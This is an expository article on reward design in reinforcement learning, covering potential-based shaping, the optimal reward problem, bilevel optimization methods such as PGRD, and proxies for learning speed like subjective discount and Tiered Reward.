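# Designing rewards that make reinforcement learning faster: bilevel optimization and fidelity to the task

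## Background: rewards, learning speed and optimization in two levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical rewards. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, instead of programming the behaviour directly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase the total. Many reward functions have the same best behaviour, but an agent may need far longer to find it under one of them than under another. The designer can therefore train the agent on a different reward from the one that defines the task. One line of research chooses this training reward by optimization in two levels. An outer procedure adjusts the reward to improve the trained agent's performance on the original task, and an inner procedure trains an agent on each adjusted reward. The risk is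 that a reward tuned for speed may no longer favour the behaviour the designer wanted.

### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

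A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it has adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network. The quantity that the agent should make large is the expected discounted return,

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation runs over the chance in both the policy and the environment. Discounting makes distant rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives after ten further steps keeps about 35% of its face value.

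Two further quantities do most of the work in the theory. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π, and the action value Q^π(s, a) is the same thing when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ].

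An agent that knew Q\* would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning tries to find Q\* directly. It keeps a table (or a network) of estimates and, after every step, moves one of them a little towards the right-hand side of that equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

with α a small step size. Policy-gradient methods adjust θ instead, in the direction that raises the return. Up to a constant factor, that direction is

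∇_θ J(θ) = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) ],

so that actions with high values become more probable. Both rules depend on the reward at every update, which is why the choice of reward affects the whole course of learning as well as its end point.

### Why a delayed reward slows learning

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to n. It starts in cell 0, against a wall, and can step left or right. Entering cell n gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. This reward is called sparse because almost every step gives nothing. Sparse rewards are popular because they are easy to get right. The designer only has to recognise success, not know how to achieve it.

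An untrained agent in the corridor starts with all its estimates at zero and steps left or right at random. Until it reaches the goal, every Q-learning update is 0 + γ · 0 − 0 = 0 and the policy-gradient estimate is also zero, so the agent learns nothing. A random walk takes n(n + 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which is 110 steps for n = 10 and 10,100 for n = 100, while the direct route takes only n. If the designer returns the agent to the start after every n steps, reaching the goal takes even longer, because all n steps must be toward it. The probability of that is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10.

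Learning is still slow after the agent first reaches the goal. After that first success, Q-learning has changed only one number, the value of stepping right from cell n − 1. If the agent walks directly to the goal, each later success carries that value back one more cell, so it takes about n successes before the estimates for cell 0 favor going right. A simple policy-gradient learner instead reinforces every action on the successful path, including wasted steps to the left. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the same two obstacles in general terms: without a non-zero reward the agent has nothing to update on, and when a reward finally comes after a long sequence of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it.

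Devidze proves that a better reward can greatly speed up learning in a chain with two arms. The agent starts in the middle. An arm of length n₁ leads to an exit that gives a reward, and an arm of length n₂ leads to an exit that gives none. With the task reward alone, a stylised learner related to Q-learning needs at least 2^(n₁−1) steps in expectation to reach an optimal policy. With a designed reward, which combines a learned term with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, the expected number is at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both arms have length 20, the learner needs more than half a million steps with the task reward and at most 42 with the designed one. The result shows that the gap can be enormous even when the task stays the same, but I would not read the ratio as typical, because the learner and the rewards are heavily simplified and a plain random walk does not take exponentially long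 to get down a corridor.

A dense reward, by contrast, returns a non-zero number at most steps. It speeds up learning if it soon makes good and bad actions look different, which not every dense reward does. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the example of a grid world with +10 for entering the goal and −1 for entering any other cell. Every step has a reward, but away from the goal the reward is the same in all directions. It may push the agent to try new actions, because their estimated values are still zero while those of the actions already tried have fallen, but it does not point towards the goal.

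### Shaping rewards and the potential-based form

The oldest way to speed up learning is to add guidance to the task reward r. The agent then trains on r̂ = r + F, where the added term F(s, a, s′) is called a shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explicitly uses the sum for training and r alone for evaluation.

A bonus for each step to the right, the obvious choice of F in the corridor, can leave the agent with no reason to reach the goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example with no discounting, in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Since it can do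 this forever, the goal is no longer worth reaching. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered a similar problem when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The repair is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and set

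F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, potentials that rise by 3 per state turn the step back from a cost of 1 into a cost of 4. Going forward and back now loses 2, just as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds in general: adding a shaping reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the function Φ. The proof is short, because the discounted sum of the shaping terms along any path telescopes:

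Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γᵗ [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ]

= [ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + [ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) ] + … + [ γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) ]

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the task never ends, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If the task ends, the designer has to remove that term, and the standard way is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential does not automatically satisfy this condition. The other term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so shaping shifts all returns from that state by the same constant and does not change the ranking of policies.

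Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer changes the reward in any way beyond adding a potential-based term and applying a positive linear rescaling, the best policy for the new reward may be a poor one for the task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers often do know more, so limiting them to these two changes excludes many rewards that would have been harmless for the task at hand.

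The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. It holds for any Φ, including one that rises steadily towards the wrong end of the corridor, and an agent with that potential would do worse for a long time than one with no shaping. Bahrpeyma also notes that the invariance results show that shaping is safe, not that it helps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose table starts at Φ instead of zero. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at each state's value, and it helps the learner roughly to the extent that the guess is right.

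The best choice for Φ is V\* itself. The expected immediate training reward then becomes Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would behave perfectly. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a step right yields 0 from any cell, and a step left from a cell with another cell behind it yields −0.19 · V\*(s). But V\* is more or less what the agent is supposed to learn, so designers use rough approximations. In the grid-world experiments that Klassen presents, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, and the potential is minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

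Müller and Kudenko found in 2025, as Bahrpeyma reports, that adding a constant to Φ measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. By the telescoping argument, this shift should make no meaningful difference. Rewards that are equivalent in theory can therefore still affect learning differently.

### Choosing the reward by bilevel optimization

If speed depends on the reward and on the learner together, a natural move is to put the learner inside the objective. Let the training reward r̂ have adjustable parameters φ. These may be the entries of a table, the weights of a network, or a single number that scales a bonus. Train the learner on r̂ and call the resulting policy parameters θ(φ). The designer then solves

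maximize over φ: J(θ(φ)), where θ(φ) is what the learner returns when trained on r̂ with parameters φ.

This is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization problem contains another. The method depends on the two levels using different rewards. The inner problem trains a policy on r̂. The outer problem chooses φ, and its objective J always measures return under the task reward r.

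| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r, task reward | the reward that defines what the designer wants; papers also call it extrinsic, primary, true or original |
| r̂, training reward | the reward on which the agent actually trains |
| φ | the parameters of the training reward |
| θ | the parameters of the policy |
| J | the expected discounted return under r |
| Φ | a potential over states, unrelated to φ |
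| learner | the agent together with its learning algorithm, step sizes and data budget |
| fidelity | the degree to which policies that do well on r̂ also do well on r |

The definition of the learner is deliberately broad, because the learner's limits are one reason to train on something other than the task reward. Suppose that r̂ in the corridor is r + φ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal. No value of φ changes the optimal policy, so for a learner with unlimited time all values score equally and the outer problem is pointless. If the learner stops after a few hundred steps, the scores differ, because a positive φ favours steps to the right from the outset, φ = 0 leaves the agent to wander, and a negative φ sends it back to the wall.

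The inner problem can be as small as a single update. In one of Devidze's formulations, θ(φ) is the current θ plus one policy-gradient step on the training reward, and the outer problem is to find the φ that makes that step most useful for the task. At the other extreme, the inner problem is to train the agent to convergence, and the result is evaluated only then. The formula is the same in both cases, but the outer problem optimizes for different things, since a reward that makes the next step as good as possible may not give the best policy after a million steps.

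Various parties can take the outer role. A human designer who writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward is already solving the outer problem by hand, slowly and with few samples. Devidze distinguishes two ways of automating it. In the teacher-driven setting, an expert who already has an optimal policy and its values designs a reward for somebody else's benefit. This sounds circular until one considers who the learner might be: among the applications are educational games and virtual-reality training simulators, where the learner is a person and handing over the solution would defeat the purpose. The teacher can check a candidate reward against the known solution, and may not need to train anyone in order to score it. In the agent-driven setting, the agent adjusts its own training reward while it learns, with no expert to consult. (The boundary blurs when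 the expert has only a rough potential to offer.)

The outer problem is hardest when the agent itself has to solve it, because its only evidence about J is the task reward it has collected so far. In the corridor, that reward is zero until the first success, so every φ looks equally good and neither the outer nor the inner problem makes progress. Devidze raises this objection against earlier self-supervised methods and adds the bonus for rarely seen states to address it.

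## The optimal reward problem and how learning speed enters it

Natural selection favours reproduction, but animals also find play and exploration rewarding, which are only distantly related to producing offspring. To explain this, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed that evolution selects rewards based on what an animal achieves when it learns from them. They turned this idea into a definition that applies to any learning agent, which was an early general statement of the two-level problem.

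Fix a learner A, a set of training rewards that it can use, a distribution over environments, and a fitness function F, which gives a number to the whole history h of the learner's life in one environment. The optimal reward is then

r̂\* = the r̂ in the set that maximizes E[ F(h) ],

where h is the history that A produces when it trains on r̂, and the expectation runs over environments and over chance within each life. If F adds up the task reward r, this is the outer problem of the previous section, and the learner's life is the inner one. The set has to include r itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse than r in expectation. It is optimal only for the learner A, and a different step size or a longer life may call for a different reward. F also scores the whole life, including the clumsy early part.

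### Searching for the best reward exhaustively

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry except for one step after each meal, and its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The agent learns by Q-learning during a life of 75,000 steps, and the food and water change corners only between lives. The training reward could depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of these numbers, each with its best step size and exploration rate from a coarse grid.

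The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was neither, and 1.0 when it was only thirsty. It penalizes a hungry agent 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Rewards that made relieving thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

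The same experiment also compared two kinds of thirst-blind reward. One kind gave a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise, while the other could use any two numbers. In an endless discounted task, adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, so rewards of 1 and 0 have the same optimal policy as rewards of 0.99 and −0.01. Yet the best reward of the first kind did very poorly. Singh and colleagues presume that it lacked the push towards untried actions that a small negative reward gives, as in the grid world with −1 per step. If so, the two kinds of reward performed differently only because they affected how the agent learned.

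In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box less (−0.01) than the agent's usual hungry state (−0.05). With it, the agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes and ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. With the best reward based on eating alone, the agent had to learn after step 10,000 that boxes mattered.

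The following year Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a case in which the agent was limited by missing memory rather than slow learning. A bird lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird can see a worm only when standing on it. The bird learns a model of the world and plans with it, but the model treats the current observation as the full state, so it doesn't record which corridors the bird has just checked. When trained on the task reward, the bird got stuck and averaged 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for random movement. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on a recency bonus, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. With this reward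 the bird averaged 408.7 worms, because the bonus made it move systematically from corridor to corridor.

No amount of extra training would have helped the bird that was given the task reward, since its planner was already acting optimally on a faulty model. Potential-based shaping could not have helped either, because the bird needs to keep exploring throughout its life and, as Singh and colleagues note, the influence of shaping fades as learning proceeds.

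These results are existence proofs from worlds the researchers built themselves, with reward features they chose because they expected them to help. They also required a lot of computation. In the boxes world with food from the start, testing 54,000 rewards in 200 sampled environments, with 10,000 steps per life, takes 108 billion simulated steps for just one setting of the learner's step size and exploration rate.

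### Why a limited agent can do better on another reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, offered a general explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The designer judges an agent by the task return of its behaviour. The reward inside the agent is one more design parameter, like a step size, and nothing requires it to equal the task reward.
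2. Limits on computing, memory and data restrict the designer to some of the agents that are possible in principle.
3. In many environments, the best of these agents trained on the task reward earns less task return than the best agent possible in principle.
4. The designer can choose among training rewards that include the task reward. Choosing the reward together with the other parameters therefore cannot do worse than choosing the other parameters alone.
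5. In many environments it does strictly better, because some other reward leads the limited agent to useful behaviour that it would not find with the task reward.

Few people would dispute the first three premises, and the fourth follows from the definitions. The argument depends mainly on the fifth, which Sorg and colleagues call a conjecture. They support it with five experiments, in which they impose a known limit on an agent and look for a reward that makes up for it.

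The first experiment varies d, the number of steps the bird plans ahead. The bird now sees the worm, but it can be up to 8 steps from eating it. At depth 0 it moves at random whatever its reward. At depths between 0 and 8, a worm beyond the planning horizon does not affect its plans, and the recency bonus gives it something to pursue until a worm comes within range. At some of these depths the bonus helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning, but it did not help at depth 8 or above.

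In other experiments, the agent is limited by a wrong model of its world. In one world, the bird's location sensor cannot tell apart the two cells of a dark room. With the task reward, the bird kept walking in and out of the room, expecting to come out on the far side, and earned 0.0138 worms per step. With a reward that penalized states where the model had been making errors, it took the long way round and earned 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 earned by the best agent that avoids the room. In another world, where a fan blew the bird back, it earned 0.0782 with the same reward, compared with 0.0335 with the task reward and 0.0806 with a reward tuned to that world. Because these experiments mostly keep the agent's other parameters fixed, they show that a new reward beats the task reward for a particular agent, but not that the resulting agent beats every other agent the designer could have built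 with the available resources.

The advantage disappears for an unlimited agent. If the designer can choose any mapping from histories to actions, one of the available mappings has the highest task return. An agent that perfectly maximizes the task reward will find it, so no other reward can lead to a higher task return. Sorg and colleagues state this as a conjecture too, although it is hard to see how it could be false under such a broad definition of "unlimited".

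The definition rules out ignorance as well as slow hardware. A Q-learning agent with unlimited computing power still starts with no knowledge, and a lifetime of 10,000 steps may end before it learns the best policy. According to Singh and colleagues, a simple fitness-based reward would be enough if the agent could learn for long enough, in a stationary environment, with an algorithm guaranteed to converge. So slow learning is one of the limits that a training reward can offset, along with short-horizon planning and inaccurate models.

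### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

Exhaustive search does not use the designer's knowledge of how the agent turns rewards into actions. If the agent plans, it does this through a computation that can be differentiated. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses this fact in Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), an algorithm that improves the reward while the agent is acting.

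At each step, the agent looks at its current observation o and scores every action by planning d steps ahead with its model T:

Q_d(o, a) = r̂(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b), with Q₀ = r̂.

It then picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(τ Q_d(o, a)), where a larger τ favours the top score more strongly. The reward parameters φ determine the scores and the scores determine the probabilities, so φ serves as the parameters of a policy. Differentiating the recursion gives

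∇_φ Q_d(o, a) = ∇_φ r̂(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) ∇_φ Q_{d−1}(o′, b\*),

where b\* is the action that the planner prefers at o′. This has the same form as the planning recursion, so the agent can compute both together. The derivative of the log-probability is

∇_φ log π(a | o) = τ [ ∇_φ Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b π(b | o) ∇_φ Q_d(o, b) ].

PGRD keeps a fading sum z of these derivatives for its recent actions. When a task reward r arrives, PGRD changes φ by α · r · z, apart from a small term that keeps φ from growing without limit. This makes the planner more likely to repeat what it did just before the reward came. PGRD changes φ in response to the task reward, not the training reward that guides the planning. Under standard conditions on the step sizes, φ converges to a stable point of an approximate gradient, typically a local optimum.

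At depth 0 the planner's scores are r̂ itself, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method with r̂ as its table of action preferences. Deeper planning can produce the same scores if r̂ has a separate entry for every observation and action. For any scores C(o, a) that would produce good behaviour, setting r̂(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b) makes C satisfy the Bellman equation for r̂ in the agent's own model. Unlimited planning then returns exactly C, however wrong the model is. When Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model without the internal walls, PGRD still reached optimal behaviour at every depth they tested, although it took more than ten times as long as with a good model. Such a reward corrects for one planner's mistakes, so it may not help a planner with a better model.

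*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) scaled the method up to Atari games. The planner, UCT, simulates possible futures in the game emulator and scores each action by the average discounted reward of the futures that begin with it. The training reward is the change in game score plus a bonus that a convolutional neural network computes from the last four screens. Because each action's score is an average, its derivative with respect to a reward h steps into a simulated future is γʰ divided by the number of futures that began with that action. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The original PGRD gradient was so noisy that the weights could diverge, so Guo and colleagues subtracted a running average of the task reward to reduce the noise.

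They trained the bonus for up to 5,000 games or a million steps, froze it, and played 20 test games with 100 simulated futures per decision. The bonus raised the score significantly in 18 of 25 games, and more than tenfold in four of them, including Breakout. Running the network increased planning time from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so some of the gain came from extra computing.

### Where speed enters the objective

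PGRD and its Atari version learn a reward that the planner applies immediately and in full, so no policy learns from it. A reward can be "faster to learn from" only when the inner problem trains a policy. Whether the outer objective favors faster learning then depends on when it evaluates that policy.

If the inner problem is solved exactly, all rewards with the same single optimal policy get the same outer score, regardless of how fast the agent learns from them. This happened in the corridor for a learner with unlimited time. The task reward already gets the highest possible score, so the designer has no reason to look for another.

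One remedy is to stop training after K updates and score the policy at that point, J(θ_K(φ)). Another is to add up the return over the whole of training, J(θ₀) + J(θ₁(φ)) + … + J(θ_K(φ)). These two objectives can rank rewards differently. In an invented example, rewards A, B and C have the same optimal policy, with a return of 1, and differ only in how a learner progresses under them.

| Training reward | Return during 100 updates | Solved exactly | After 20 updates | After 100 updates | Summed over 100 updates |
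|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 for 10 updates, then 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 72 |
| B | 0 for 50 updates, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 0 for 90 updates, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A is the best choice under a budget of 20 updates. Under a budget of 100, A is worse than B and C, which tie even though B reaches the same level 40 updates sooner. The sum is different for all three, and it is highest for A because 40 additional updates of decent play outweigh a better final policy. Whether A is the right choice for the designer depends on whether the agent does useful work while it trains. For a robot that trains in simulation and then works for years, the final policy matters more.

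Existing methods make this choice differently. The original experiments of Singh and colleagues use the sum, because fitness accumulates over a life of fixed length. One of Sorg and colleagues' five experiments also uses the sum. In it, a Q-learning agent swings up a two-link arm, and the score is the total number of steps it needs for 50 successes. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses the sum for neural-network learners, under the name "lifetime return", and mentions the return of the final episode as an alternative. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses the shortest possible budget, measuring the task return after a single policy update.

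PGRD's objective is the average task reward per step over an infinite run, so a finite period of slow progress has no effect on it. Learning speed also has no effect on the objective of a method that computes its outer gradient only at the learner's convergence point, unless the designer adds something to the objective to account for speed.

That addition is the remaining way to account for learning speed. The designer keeps the exact inner solution and maximizes J(θ(φ)) + λ · I(φ), where I is a proxy for learning speed computed from the reward itself, and λ is its weight. The proxy might measure, for example, how much better the best action is than the second best when only the next few steps are counted. This suits Devidze's teacher-driven setting, where the expert can restrict the search to rewards that keep the known optimal policy optimal. The first term is then the same for all of these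 rewards, so I(φ) alone determines which is chosen. How well this works depends on how closely the proxy matches the speed at which real agents learn.

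## Measuring how fast a reward teaches without training an agent

The direct way to measure how fast an agent learns from a reward is to train agents on it. One run is rarely enough, because luck in exploration affects the result. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) averaged 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps for each of about 5,000 rewards, a total of about 50 billion steps for one very small environment. A designer who knows how the environment works can compute a proxy for learning speed with far less computation, then use it to optimize the reward.

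A proxy for learning speed has to measure more than whether the reward describes the task correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking a reward implies. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies. But potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot detect when shaping speeds up learning.

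### Ten million random rewards

Sowerby and colleagues started with a textbook grid world that contains a goal and a patch of lava. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They fixed a target policy π⁺, which specifies the right action in every state, and called a reward correct if π⁺ is its optimal policy. Then they drew about 10 million reward functions at random, each with a value between −1 and 1 for every state. About 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, were correct.

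They trained a Q-learning agent on each correct reward and counted the steps on which the action it valued most was the one in π⁺. Total reward would have been a poor measure, because higher numbers everywhere don't make a reward a better guide to the target behaviour. The counts differed widely, although all 5,000 rewards eventually lead to the same policy.

Two properties of a reward might explain the difference. The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions, Q\*(s, a₁) − Q\*(s, a₂). If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's estimates can make it prefer the wrong action. The other property is how far ahead the agent has to look. Q-learning converges faster with a smaller discount factor, but Sowerby and colleagues treat γ as part of the task, so the designer cannot lower it. They instead define the subjective discount of a reward as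 the smallest γ̃ such that π⁺ is optimal for every discount factor from γ̃ up to γ. If the subjective discount is low, the right actions are optimal even for an agent that gives future rewards little weight, although the actual agent still trains with γ.

Among the 5,000 correct rewards, a low subjective discount reliably, though not perfectly, predicted fast learning. Devidze's informativeness score also uses short horizons, and one method for learning shaping weights directly penalizes a high discount factor.

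### Finding the reward with a linear program

Random search found rewards with subjective discounts as low as about 0.55. To find rewards with even lower discounts, Sowerby and colleagues wrote the search as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.

Let the training reward be a weighted sum of state features, r̂(s) = Σ_i φ_i f_i(s). In the grid world there are three features, for the goal, the lava and ordinary squares, so φ consists of three numbers. For each feature, define

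d_i(s) = f_i(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, π⁺(s)) d_i(s′),

d_i(s, a) = f_i(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) d_i(s′).

The first quantity is the discounted amount of feature i that the agent meets if it follows π⁺ from s. The second is the same amount if it first takes action a. Neither depends on φ, so the designer computes them once. The value of following π⁺ is then Σ_i φ_i d_i(s), and the value of deviating for one step is Σ_i φ_i d_i(s, a). Write d̃_i for the same quantities computed with γ̃ in place of γ. The program chooses φ and δ to

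maximize δ

subject to Σ_i φ_i d_i(s) ≥ Σ_i φ_i d_i(s, a) + δ,

Σ_i φ_i d̃_i(s) ≥ Σ_i φ_i d̃_i(s, a) + δ,

−1 ≤ φ_i ≤ 1,

for every feature i, every state s and every action a other than π⁺(s).

If δ is positive, deviating from π⁺ for a single action lowers the return at either discount, so π⁺ is optimal at both. δ is also the smallest action gap over all states. The limits on φ are necessary because a designer could otherwise make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up the reward. The constraints apply only at γ̃ and γ, but the definition of the subjective discount also covers every discount in between.

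The program takes the subjective discount γ̃ as given, so the designer solves it for a series of values and looks for the lowest one that works. In the grid world, that value was effectively zero. The resulting reward was −0.0223 for an ordinary square, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in the textbook. Over 100,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the textbook one, which is about 29% fewer mistakes. Scaled so that an ordinary square gives −0.04, the new reward gives 1.10 for the goal and −1.79 for lava, so the main change is a much harsher lava penalty.

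The lowest subjective discount did not give the fastest learning, however. When Sowerby and colleagues solved the program across the whole range of γ̃ and trained agents on each result, an intermediate value did best. They suggest that this is a kind of regularization, similar to earlier work in which planners with inaccurate models did better when they looked less far ahead. There may be a simpler explanation in how the program is set up. Because r̂ depends only on the current state, all actions in a state have the same value at a discount of zero, so the gap shrinks towards zero as γ̃ falls. Sowerby and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.01 for this reason. When γ̃ = γ, the second set of constraints duplicates the first, and the program only maximizes the gap. Neither a large gap nor a low subjective discount is therefore a sufficient objective on its own, and finding the best balance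 still takes some training runs.

### Goal rewards, step penalties and subgoals

Sowerby and colleagues then compared hand-written and optimized rewards on a chain of 60 states, with the start at the left end, the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95.

| Training reward on the chain | Subjective discount (with a gap of at least 0.01) |
|---|---|
| Goal reward: 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| Step penalty: 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9249 |
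| Both: 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 |
| Both, with −0.7 at every third state | 0.9510 |
| Both, with rising values at every third state | 0.8232 |
| A separate optimized value for every state | 0.2128 |

Of the first three rewards, the goal reward was the slowest and the other two performed similarly, as expected from their subjective discounts. The smallest action gaps are 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step penalty and 0.0509 for both together.

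The proxy ranks these rewards correctly here, but the difference in gaps cannot be what makes the step penalty faster. Every value under the step penalty is 20 times the value under the goal reward, minus 20. The factor of 20 accounts for the whole difference in gaps, and it has no effect on which actions a tabular Q-learning agent prefers. The shift by 20 does matter, because it makes a table that starts at zero too optimistic under the step penalty, which leads the agent to try new actions. The goal reward has no such effect, but an agent using it would make the same choices as one with the step penalty if its table started at 1. According to Sowerby and colleagues, Koenig and Simmons argued in 1993 that the learning time from a zero table can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, while a number of steps proportional to |A||S|² is enough under a step penalty.

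With a constant reward of −0.7 at each of the 19 subgoals, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals, because going back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour is almost as good as walking to the goal. An agent that does this gets −0.85 per step on average, while one that walks towards the goal gets −0.9 until it is nearly there. Counted from the first subgoal, the discounted total is about −16.8 for walking to the goal and −16.9 for going back and forth forever, so the target policy is only just optimal. The optimized subgoal values rise towards the goal, and the agent learned much faster with them.

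The results for dense rewards were similar. The program's dense reward rises from state to state in a sawtooth pattern, and every value before the goal is negative, so the agent has no reason to linger. Sowerby and colleagues also picked another correct dense reward with an action gap near zero, and the agent learned far more slowly from it.

### Tiered Reward

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, a team that includes Sowerby and Littman, call that approach impractical for this reason and offer a rule that requires no optimization. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best and gives all states in a tier the same reward. With three tiers (obstacles, background and goals), where reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode, the rewards must satisfy

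r̂_obstacle < r̂_background / (1 − γ) < r̂_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. Reaching the goal must return more than that, and hitting an obstacle must return less. Putting the three rewards in the right order is not enough. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for the background and 0 for the goal, endless wandering returns −9, so the agent does better by jumping into the lava and ending the episode with −1. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards with the right order for the grid world, and 90.5% of them produced policies that were worse than some other policy in every respect.

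"Worse in every respect" has an exact meaning. One policy dominates another if, by every time step t, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and the two do not tie throughout. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The inequality guarantees that a policy that is optimal for the tiered reward is Pareto-optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. To see why, compare an episode that reaches the goal at step t + 1 with one that reaches it at step t. The return changes by

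γᵗ (1 − γ) [ r̂_background / (1 − γ) − r̂_goal ],

which is negative, so arriving later always costs something. The same calculation for obstacles gives a positive number, so hitting one later is always better. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible.

The guarantee does not specify which Pareto-optimal policy the agent will learn. A policy that reaches the goal more often but hits more obstacles can be Pareto-optimal, and so can a more cautious one. The exact reward values determine which one the agent learns, so a designer who cares about this trade-off still has to choose those values with the environment in mind.

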